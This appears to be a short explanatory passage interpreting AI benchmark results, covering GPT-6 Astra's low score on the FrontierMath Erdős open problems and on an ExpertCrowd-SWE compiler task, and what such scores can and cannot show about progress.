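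Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested five AI systems and report that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%). The same model had solved 40 of 41 problems in Tier 4. A wrong answer key cannot be the cause of the low score this time, because there isn't one. A conjecture could still be mistranslated into Lean, but Bloom reviewed Epoch AI's automatic translations.

Mathematicians hadn't solved these problems either, so the low score doesn't show that models lack something mathematicians have. By 29 October, people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68, or 25%. Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Some came from attempts with larger budgets or different software than the official test allows, so the low score also doesn't show what AI can do under those conditions.

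GPT-6 Astra and six other models averaged less than 3% on the compiler task in ExpertCrowd-SWE. A human engineer's solution earned full marks, which shows that the task can be done and makes a faulty grader a less likely cause of the low scores. The instructions could still omit something the models needed, and one task is too little evidence to identify a general weakness.

The Erdős problems will be more informative about the pace of progress, because Epoch AI fixed the list before anyone knew which problems would be solved. The first 17 solutions came within about three months. The other 51 problems may well be harder, so we can't assume they will be solved at the same rate.
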